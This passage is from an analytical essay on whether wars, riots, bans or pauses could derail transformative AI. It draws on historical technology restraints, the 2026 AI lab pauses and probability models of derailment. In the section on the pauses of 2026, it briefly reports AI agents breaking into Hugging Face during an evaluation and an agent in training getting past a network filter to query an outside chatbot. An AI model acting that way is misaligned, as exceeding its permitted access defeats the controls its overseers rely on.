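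The usual reply is that competition prevents restraint. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. They thought Chinese AI would be far more dangerous to the United States than American AI.

This reply assumes that a government would gain by building first. Suppose it values a joint halt at 10, both sides building at 4, and halting while its rival builds at 0. If building alone is worth 12, the government should build regardless of what it expects the rival to do. But if its leaders think the machines might escape control and kill their makers too, building alone might be worth only 6. Halting is then the better choice whenever the rival is more likely than not to halt as well. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate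 that competition rules out restraint only under certain beliefs about the danger, and that under others the main problem is checking that the rival has stopped.

### De Garis's war over superintelligence

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains in Japan, the United States and China, expects the disagreement to end in war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicts that later this century humanity will split over "artilects", machines trillions of times more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" will regard building them as an almost religious duty, while "Terrans" will fear that the machines might exterminate humanity. Some Terrans will decide to kill the Cosmists. They would have to act before the machines became powerful enough to protect their makers, and the Cosmists, foreseeing this, would arm themselves. De Garis extrapolates from the rising death tolls of past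 wars to a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, and predicts billions of deaths.

The argument about timing is sensible, because anyone who believed superintelligence would be unstoppable would have a reason to strike early. The rest is speculation. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, so the trend he extends has not held for the past eighty years. People have not divided into two armed camps either. Nearly everyone who fears superintelligence asks for laws or treaties, and individuals carried out the attacks of April 2026.

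Governments are more plausible combatants than philosophical movements because fear of a stronger enemy could lead them to fight, even without any belief about humanity's cosmic purpose. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that a state close to dominance in AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

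### Laws and riots against machines

English cloth workers sought legal protection from machinery before they began breaking it. A sixteenth-century statute from the reign of Edward VI banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth, but many manufacturers ignored the ban. In the early 1800s croppers, who trimmed the nap by hand, petitioned Parliament to enforce the old restrictions. By then enough manufacturers wanted the machinery that Parliament suspended the restrictions instead. It repealed them in 1809, when the ban was about 250 years old.

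The violence that followed had its greatest effect on small employers. *Riotous Assemblies* (Randall, 2006) reports that Yorkshire's master dressers did not reinstall their shearing frames after the attacks, but that frames kept running in fortified mills. In Lancashire, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton with about 170 steam looms in April 1812. Another Lancashire firm, at Middleton, gave up its looms, reportedly because insurers would not cover the losses. The weavers won no concessions on power looms. By then the authorities had perhaps 35,000 soldiers available to suppress disorder.

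*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) studies the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes without the machines and 26.1 per cent of parishes with them. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would distort this comparison, so the paper also compares parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer Swing riots, but they had not been unusually peaceful before 1830, which is good evidence that the machines caused unrest.

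The evidence that the unrest held back the machines is weaker. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), an earlier version of the article, reported in its abstract that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, but the published version leaves this out.

The same study found that the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, probably because labourers there could find other work. If AI replaced workers in many occupations at once, they would have fewer other jobs to move to. Opposition could then be much broader than in any earlier dispute about machinery, and most of these workers, unlike the labourers of 1830, could vote.

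### Nuclear power

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The project's fullest case is nuclear power, which AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines in four countries.

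| Country | What stopped | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Nothing; nuclear plants supplied about 70 per cent of electricity in 2023 | – | The government chose nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public debate |
| United States | Almost all new construction | From 1978 until work began on two reactors in 2013 | Safety rules made plants very expensive |
| Germany | New construction, then all operation | No new starts after 1982; last plants closed in April 2023 | Rising costs, then a political decision after the Fukushima accident |
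| Italy | All nuclear power | Since 1990 | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 |

American opponents of nuclear power could block individual plants but never won a national ban. Most of the limits came from regulators. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, partly because the rules changed during construction. The limits then reinforced themselves, because engineers had been learning to cut costs by building plants, and that learning stopped when orders did. South Korea kept building, and its construction costs are about a quarter of American ones.

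All these countries had substitutes for nuclear power. According to AI Impacts, closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, plus $1.8 billion in climate damage and about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. But Germans still had electricity, and few could link a particular death to the policy. Italy imports electricity from France, so Italians use nuclear power without having to live near it. A reactor is also hard to hide and takes years to build, so opponents have years to try to stop it.

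No country's refusal stopped nuclear power worldwide, and China and India are still building reactors. Refusals can also weaken when demand rises. The Nation reports that the Trump administration announced a $1 billion loan to reopen a plant at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, to supply Microsoft's data centres. Here, demand for AI is loosening an old limit on nuclear power.

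### Crops, clones and unpopular research

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but the ruling had little effect on what European farmers grow. They still plant only one genetically modified crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 national governments have been free to ban cultivation of crops that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so.

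This limit has lasted for over a quarter of a century partly because Europeans give up little by keeping it. Conventional seed gives good harvests, and shops could promise customers unmodified food. The limit is also easy to enforce, because a seed company can't sell a crop widely without officials noticing. Europe still imports large amounts of soya for animal feed, much of it genetically modified, so the ban moved production abroad without ending use, as with Italy's electricity. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many plants made with a newer method, gene editing.

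The limit on human reproductive cloning is closer to worldwide. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned cloning people. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in a divided vote. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, there is still no verified human clone.

Law is probably only part of the reason nobody has cloned a human. Cloning usually fails. Dolly was the one success from 277 reconstructed eggs, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy infants. Couples who can't conceive have safer options, and a cloned baby would give no army or company an advantage. Also in 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite a strong taboo. A court sent him to prison, but only after the girls had been born. If cloning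 had appealed to as many people as AI does, somebody would probably have cloned a human by now.

Scientists can also hold back a field without any law. Stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of geoengineering, would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at roughly a thousand times as much by mid-century. No large country has tried it, because nobody has done enough research to show that the risks are small, and most climate scientists oppose the research. Such a taboo can depend on very few people. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold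 within two years.

AI Impacts' third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first covid-19 challenge trial took place only after several vaccines had passed conventional tests. Ethics boards and regulators take the blame if a trial they approve causes harm and get little credit if it succeeds, so they have good reason to refuse.

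AI Impacts points out that although the world might have gained trillions of dollars from earlier vaccines or a cooler climate, it isn't clear that any company or government could have kept much of the gain. This is the main weakness in its evidence, because the cases show that people will forgo large benefits to society but are much weaker evidence about whether a company would forgo a large profit.

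### How AI compares

By that measure AI is harder to stop. Customers pay developers directly for it, and governments expect military advantages from it that they would not have to share. Microsoft had already invested $10 billion in OpenAI when AI Impacts wrote its analysis in 2023.

Existing AI could substitute for the new AI that a limit would block, though. If governments stopped developers from training more capable systems, companies could keep using current ones to write software and answer customers' questions. A halt at the frontier would therefore cost the economy much less than a ban on all AI. But existing systems would not satisfy anyone who wanted a more capable one to cure diseases or win a war.

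Restraining AI development is also more feasible for now because a developer could hardly hide the chips and electricity that frontier training needs. AI Impacts warns, however, that outsiders may be unable to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. Inspectors would need access to the chips or the companies' records, as well as satellite photographs.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation. Innovation needs capital, educated people and a stable legal system, whereas a country that copies an existing technology already knows that it works and can see the designs. Nobody has yet built transformative AI, which makes it easier to stop. But its likely ingredients are already widespread, and thousands of researchers have staked their careers on them, so a taboo would come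 much later than it did in geoengineering.

### Opposition to data centres

In the United States, opponents have had the most success against data centres. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in three months, according to Fortune (2026).

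State politicians also filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. According to Data Center Watch, Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to impose a moratorium.

The amount of computing capacity the opponents prevented is harder to estimate. Data Center Watch's public summary counts a project delayed for six months the same as one blocked by a council, and it does not show whether the developers went elsewhere. Developers also commonly apply in several places for a single data centre, so a refusal may have little effect on their plans. The $130 billion is the planned value of whole projects, and most of it would not have been spent that quarter.

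Singapore is a clearer example of development moving across a border. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for power and land, and began to allow them again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers built in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia.

The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* goes further, suggesting that opposition is beginning to affect whether the industry can build, as well as where. That could become true if many states passed moratoria at the same time. Developers would then have to build abroad or pay more for remote sites with their own power. As with American nuclear power, local resistance would do the most damage if it produced permanent rules that raised the cost of every project. So far, opposition seems to be slowing the industry's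 growth rather than stopping it, though the figures are too crude to show by how much.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have also paused some of their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks. It explained in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

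OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI had apparently not announced a restart by early October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

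These pauses show that a developer can stop expensive work at short notice, but not that the industry will. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's incident, and Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September. The West Point argument also applies to companies. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

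On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. News agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised to match this commitment and that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's view. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Evaluators might recommend a pause, but their presence alone does not slow development.

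The US government has refused to impose a slowdown. President Donald Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Neither agreement limits what anyone may build, though such talks would have to come before any treaty that did.

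### Who wants AI slowed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No developer paused in response. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, a few months later. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support for building it.

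The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted an international agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would cap the computing power used to train AI, require owners to register all but small clusters of chips, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Signatories would monitor one another and could act against countries that refused to join.

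Hardly any of these people reject technology. Many have spent their careers building AI, and some would like to continue once they think it is safe. Kaczynski's admirers, by contrast, would object even to a perfectly safe AI. Residents who oppose a data centre often complain instead about electricity bills, water or noise, and may use chatbots every day.

An alliance of these groups could be large, but some members would be easy to satisfy. A developer can satisfy some residents by paying for new power lines or building elsewhere. Supporters of a pause for safety would have less reason to continue it if researchers found a convincing way to control advanced systems. Only people who oppose the technology itself want to end it permanently, and they have the least influence over companies and governments. Lawful opposition is therefore much more likely to delay transformative AI than to prevent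 it permanently, unless nobody ever solves the safety problem.

### What a worldwide and lasting limit would require

The closest thing to a worldwide limit on a profitable technology is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell replacements, while countries that did not join faced trade restrictions. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities took action.

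An agreement on AI could copy the trade restrictions, since so few companies make advanced chips. The United States and China would have to join first, because together they have about nine-tenths of known AI data-centre capacity. But no substitute would give a government everything it wants from advanced AI, and air monitoring cannot detect software.

A limit on AI also has to hold everywhere at once. AI Impacts observes that the risks of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, so blocking half of them removes about half the danger. If one powerful AI system could transform the world, blocking half the projects might achieve almost nothing. If five producers each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping to a limit in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five would keep to it for ten years would be only about 8 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a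 single producer. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because good inspection would deter all of them and one known violation might persuade the others to break the limit too.

Enforcement would also become harder over time. Better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance roughly every year or faster. If that continued for ten years under a ban, a project that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 100, which would fit in an ordinary building. A ban would slow this progress by ending the largest experiments, but researchers can discover some improvements with small ones. A lasting limit would therefore have to restrict research as well as data centres, and remain in force under later governments whose members did not remember why it began.

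A totalitarian government, which controls nearly every part of life, might be able to keep limits on a technology in place indefinitely. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether such a government could itself last that long. He thinks past totalitarian regimes were vulnerable for two main reasons. New leaders, such as Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union, often lacked their predecessors' commitment, and both rulers and subjects could compare their own society with richer and freer countries. Better surveillance, longer lives for dictators and genetic screening to select loyal successors could reduce the risk from uncommitted leaders, and a world government would leave no other countries to compare with.

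Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never falls, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These are guesses, since there has never been a world government, but they show how heavily he relies on rivalry between states to keep such a regime from lasting.

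The same rivalry makes an AI ban hard to maintain. A world dictatorship would have no rivals, so it could give up advanced AI without fearing that anyone else would build it. But it might prefer not to, because AI would be very useful for surveillance. A cautious regime might allow systems good enough to read everyone's messages while forbidding any that could threaten its power. Whether transformative AI had been derailed would then depend on which systems the regime forbade. The regime might also fall eventually, and its successors could resume the research. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each year, it would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years.

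## Putting a probability on AI being derailed

Most published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive don't give a separate probability that wars, epidemics or bans will derail it. Forecasters may ignore these possibilities or factor them into the date, and they don't always say which. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give dates years apart.

### How forecasters treat derailment

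The easiest approach is to extend a trend and ignore everything else. The research organisation Epoch AI has a model called the Direct Approach, which extrapolates growth in computing power, spending and algorithms. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default settings give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. A war or a moratorium affects that date only if someone adjusts the settings. The post adds that the defaults are extrapolations and do not represent the overall views of Epoch's staff.

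Other forecasters make their forecasts conditional. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, began forecasting what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then it had been unclear whether its dates allowed for attempts to slow AI. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed that they did not. The new condition clearly excludes government intervention, but it is less clear whether it excludes a war that destroys chip factories, since such a war would change what is feasible.

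Turning a conditional forecast into an ordinary one takes two more numbers. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gives an 80 per cent chance that an "automated coder" will exist by January 2035. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that a ban or disaster interrupts the work, and that the automated coder would even then have a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. The overall chance is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 74 per cent. Without the second term, the result would be 68 per cent, which is correct only if every interruption lasts past the deadline.

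The forecasting website Metaculus asks for a date without conditions in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), so forecasters should allow for everything, including collapse. But if civilisation collapsed, nobody would be left to score the answers, so a forecaster who cares about scores gains nothing by considering it. Metaculus forecasters probably allow for ordinary delays such as regulation, but in practice assume that society survives.

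### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten factors

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, assigned separate probabilities to derailment. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which they wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. This standard is much harder to meet than Karnofsky's tests, which AI could pass by automating scientific research alone.

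They divided the outcome into ten events and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The first five are technical:

- 60 per cent for the necessary algorithms
- 40 per cent for a way for AI to learn faster than humans
- 16 per cent for running costs below $25 an hour
- 60 per cent for cheap, capable robots
- 46 per cent for enough chips and electricity

Together these come to about 1.1 per cent. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment, which the pair also estimated for 2100.

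| Source of derailment | Chance of avoiding it, 2043 | Chance of avoiding it, 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| War, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five (product) | 38% | 72% |

Multiplying 1.1 per cent by 38 per cent gives the paper's final estimate of 0.4 per cent. Most of the pessimism comes from the technical estimates, but the derailment figures would leave only a 38 per cent chance of success by 2043 even if every technical obstacle disappeared.

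The regulation row corresponds to what Muehlhauser and Salamon call "disinclination". The war and pandemic rows include many disasters too small to count as collapse. Terrorism has no row, but an engineered epidemic would fall under pandemics, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered a third as likely to derail AI as either war or regulation. They assumed, though, that engineered epidemics would be more likely, and natural ones less likely, in a world on course for transformative AI.

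They put the chance of a severe depression at about 0.5 per cent a year, or 10 per cent over twenty years. The table gives only a 5 per cent chance that a depression derails AI, so they must have expected about half of such depressions to end soon enough not to derail it. Sanders said they had treated wars and pandemics similarly, considering only the most severe and assuming that a good fraction of those would not delay AI past 2043.

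The chance of avoiding derailment is higher for 2100 than for 2043, despite the extra time for things to go wrong, because the figures in both columns measure whether AI misses a date, not whether it ever arrives. A ten-year interruption in the 2030s could easily make AI miss 2043 but would hardly affect its chance of arriving by 2100. For the same reason, they advised anyone who expects AGI within five to ten years to reduce the derailment odds.

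### Objections to the multiplication

Readers of the forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, challenged the method. One suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for making almost any outcome look unlikely, even one that later happened, by listing enough uncertain steps. Ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each give only 11 per cent. The danger is greatest when other routes to the outcome avoid some of the steps. Sanders replied that they had taken care over this and asked which routes they had missed. Someone in the same discussion defended the method on the grounds that businesses use it quite successfully to predict how many customers will complete a purchase. But businesses can count how many customers drop out at each step, and nobody has such data for AI.

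Another reader objected that several of the steps tend to succeed or fail together. If AI becomes cheap to run, for example, companies have more reason to build chip factories. Sanders agreed, and said that this was why each estimate assumed success at the earlier steps. Without that assumption, he said, the estimate for chips and electricity would have been far below 46 per cent. Conditional estimates do solve the problem in principle.

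The conditions become hard to imagine by the last row of the table, where a forecaster has to picture a world that already has the algorithms, robots and factories, and has come through regulation, war and pandemic. A third reader doubted that such a world would be as prone to depressions as the past was, since AI would be doing much of the work. Sanders expected AI to speed up growth only moderately before it became cheap and widespread, so he thought history was still a fair guide to the years before that.

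The most damaging criticism seems to be from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that a war or a chip shortage makes AI harder to build but not impossible. He thought a forecast should therefore add the delays from such obstacles and subtract any time saved elsewhere, and that it made little sense to multiply the chances of avoiding each obstacle. Sanders answered that the 70 per cent for war was the chance that war would not delay AI past 2043, and that most wars would not delay it that long.

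That clarifies the number, but delays still add up. Suppose AI would otherwise be ready in 2037, six years before the deadline. A five-year delay from a war would not push it past 2043, nor would a three-year delay from a depression, but the two together would. If AI would otherwise be ready in 2042, either delay would be enough. The chance of derailment by war therefore depends heavily on how early AI would have arrived without the war. Sanders partly accepted this, saying that their derailment odds were higher than Christiano's because they expected AI, if it came at all, to come near the deadline.

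The method also cannot account for a war that speeds up AI, as the Second World War sped up computing in Britain and America. One reader gave about a 20 per cent chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war started before 2030. Sanders considered this a reasonable disagreement. If war could speed up AI as well as delay it, the 70 per cent estimate is too low for anyone who otherwise shares the paper's view of war.

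The technical estimates have held up less well than the derailment ones. The 16 per cent for running costs depends on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does, which Christiano argued was far too high. If it were right, matching human vision should have taken millions of times more computing power than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of visual tests. Sanders said he could be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat, and that making it ten to a hundred times lower would raise the 16 per cent by 10 to 20 percentage points. That would raise the final answer only to between 0.6 and 0.9 per cent.

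Progress since then has been faster than those odds suggest, at least in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed about half the time at some programming tasks that would take a person years. The tasks must be easy to check and require little originality, and AI would be reliable only on much shorter ones. This doesn't show that robots will be cheap by 2043. But if the five technical chances were 90 per cent each, their product would be 59 per cent, and the final estimate would be 22 per cent even with the original derailment figures. Derailment would then be a bigger obstacle than technology. The derailment figures would have to improve too, since faster technical progress would leave more time to recover from a delay.

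### A model with two rates

A simpler model avoids fixing a date. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which transformative AI arrives, and *h* the hazard rate of derailment. If both are constant and independent, the chance that neither has happened after *t* years is e^(−(*a*+*h*)*t*). Derailment comes first at time *t* if nothing has happened until then and derailment happens at that moment. Adding up this chance over all future times gives

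∫₀^∞ *h* e^(−(*a*+*h*)*t*) d*t* = *h*/(*h* + *a*).

The chance that derailment comes first is its share of the combined rate. The rates used here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If the derailment rate *h* is 0.5 per cent a year and the AI arrival rate *a* is 10 per cent, an average wait of ten years for AI, the chance is 0.5/10.5, or about 5 per cent. If *a* is only 2 per cent, an average wait of fifty years, the chance is 0.5/2.5, or 20 per cent.

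Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 62 per cent chance of derailment over the twenty years to 2043 is equivalent to a hazard rate of nearly 5 per cent a year, and their 28 per cent chance over the 77 years to 2100 is equivalent to about 0.4 per cent a year. The second rate is the better guide for *h*, because only a long interruption is likely to delay AI past 2100. It is still a guess by two people, and it mostly concerns war and regulation.

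The chance of a permanent halt is this result multiplied by the chance that nobody ever takes the work up again. Rodriguez's work on recovery suggests that the second chance is small after most collapses. If it were 10 per cent, the chance of a permanent halt would be about 0.5 per cent with the faster arrival rate and 2 per cent with the slower one.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Neither rate is likely to stay constant, since progress in AI may raise both. Doubling both would not change the result, because the factors cancel out. It would matter much more if the danger rose mainly at the end, as Chalmers thought opposition might.

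Suppose AI would arrive in exactly three years in one world and exactly 25 in another. If the hazard rate is a steady 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of derailment is 1.5 per cent in the first world and 12 per cent in the second. If the rate instead rises to 10 per cent a year in the last two years before AI arrives, the chances become 19 and 28 per cent. A short wait then gives much less protection, because both worlds go through the same dangerous two years.

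Catastrophes also tend to occur together, so treating them as independent makes the total risk of derailment look too high. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table, the chance of avoiding derailment by both war and depression is 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5 per cent. If depressions derailed AI only in worlds where a war had already done so, the chance would be 70 per cent. But clustering can also make derailment worse, because a war that follows an epidemic may turn a delay of a few years into one of decades.

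Someone unsure about the arrival rate should work out the chance of derailment at each plausible rate and average those chances, rather than average the rates first. If *a* is equally likely to be 10 or 2 per cent, the chance that derailment comes first is the average of 5 and 20 per cent, or about 12 per cent. Putting the average rate of 6 per cent into the formula gives only 8 per cent. A single best guess gives too little weight to the slow case, where most of the danger lies.

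Finally, the model treats derailment as permanent, but some events would only delay AI. Losing Taiwan's chip factories might delay it by three to eight years. If AI would otherwise have arrived in 2029, it would then arrive between 2032 and 2037, and a forecast of AI by 2043 would still be correct. Anyone choosing a value for *h* therefore has to decide first how long a delay must be to count as derailment. An eight-year delay would also add about 4 percentage points of risk, at 0.5 per cent a year.

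### Timelines from 2026

The AI Futures Project has some of the shortest timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known forecaster, uses a simple extrapolation as one check on the group's model. He estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. An automated coder would mean a speed-up of about 20, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

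The starting figure is uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound is a speed-up of 1.04, from a study by the evaluation organisation METR, which believes its result was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 would take nearly nine doublings and move the date to about spring 2030. The date is therefore much less sensitive to how useful AI is today than to the doubling time, which an interruption could lengthen. Because of OpenAI's pauses this summer, development has probably already been slower than was technically feasible.

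AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He expects AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks soon afterwards. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that by August his median for this expert-level AI was less than two and a half years away. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland gives a later date, and the same reader noticed that the gap between their dates had not narrowed, which is a reason not to treat either date as settled.

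A panel of specialists surveyed in April and May gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of one after 2065.

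Experts think AGI is more likely than not by about 2057. The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees this century. That 20 per cent can't be used as an estimate of permanent derailment, because it also includes technical failure and disagreement about whether a system qualifies. The experts may also be underestimating the pace of progress. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

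Metaculus falls between the two. In October 2025 its forecasters gave a median of June 2033 for the first general AI system, with a middle range from October 2028 to June 2045. By March 2026 the median was September 2032, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki.

The table applies the formula to these dates, with waits counted from October 2026. It converts each median wait into a constant rate, *a* (0.69 divided by the wait in years), and assumes a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent.

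| Forecast | Median | What the date assumes | Chance that derailment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI that matches top experts | By early 2029 | Development as fast as is technically feasible | 2% |
| Metaculus, first general AI | September 2032 | Nothing stated, but probably that society survives | 4% |
| Panel superforecasters, AGI | 2047 | Panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100 | 13% |
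| Panel experts, AGI | 2050 | Panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100 | 15% |

The calculation suits Kokotajlo's forecast best, because his date leaves out any deliberate slowdown. The other dates already include some delays, so adding the full hazard rate counts those delays twice. The experts' dates are also closer together than a constant rate implies, and using their quartiles directly gives about 12 per cent instead of 15. But the choice of hazard rate matters more than either correction. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance ranges from 0.4 per cent for Kokotajlo's date to 3 per cent for the experts'. At 2 per cent, it ranges from 7 to 41 per cent.

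There is also no good way to choose between the timelines. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast and finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years, but that none seems especially reliable.

Engineered epidemics account for only a small part of any of these hazard rates. The biological risk experts in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 3 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is about 0.04 per cent a year. With *h* at that level, the chance that such an epidemic comes before AI is 1.4 per cent on the panel experts' timeline and 0.1 per cent on Kokotajlo's. If one in ten of these epidemics ended AI research for good, the chance of a permanent halt would be about one in 700 on the slower timeline and one in 7,000 on the faster one. The tournament's figure includes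 accidents and attacks by states, so the share due to terrorists would be lower. But the figure leaves out smaller attacks that lead to a war or a ban on AI.

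## How catastrophic-risk analysis values a future without transformative AI

How much a one-in-700 chance of a permanent halt matters depends on how bad the halt would be. Analysts of catastrophic risk count the loss of a technology separately from loss of life, because either can happen without the other. An epidemic could kill a tenth of humanity and delay AI by only a few years. A permanent worldwide ban might kill nobody directly, yet deprive every later generation of whatever AI would have given them.

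*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar distinction. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is larger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years and civilisation has existed for only a few thousand. Bostrom extends this reasoning to survivors who never rebuild or who stop advancing, because their descendants would never achieve most of what they could have.

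### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) divided threats to humanity's future into four classes. In defining them, he used "posthuman" to mean a later stage of civilisation whose members have much greater capacities than people have now.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A terrorist releases a "doomsday virus" |
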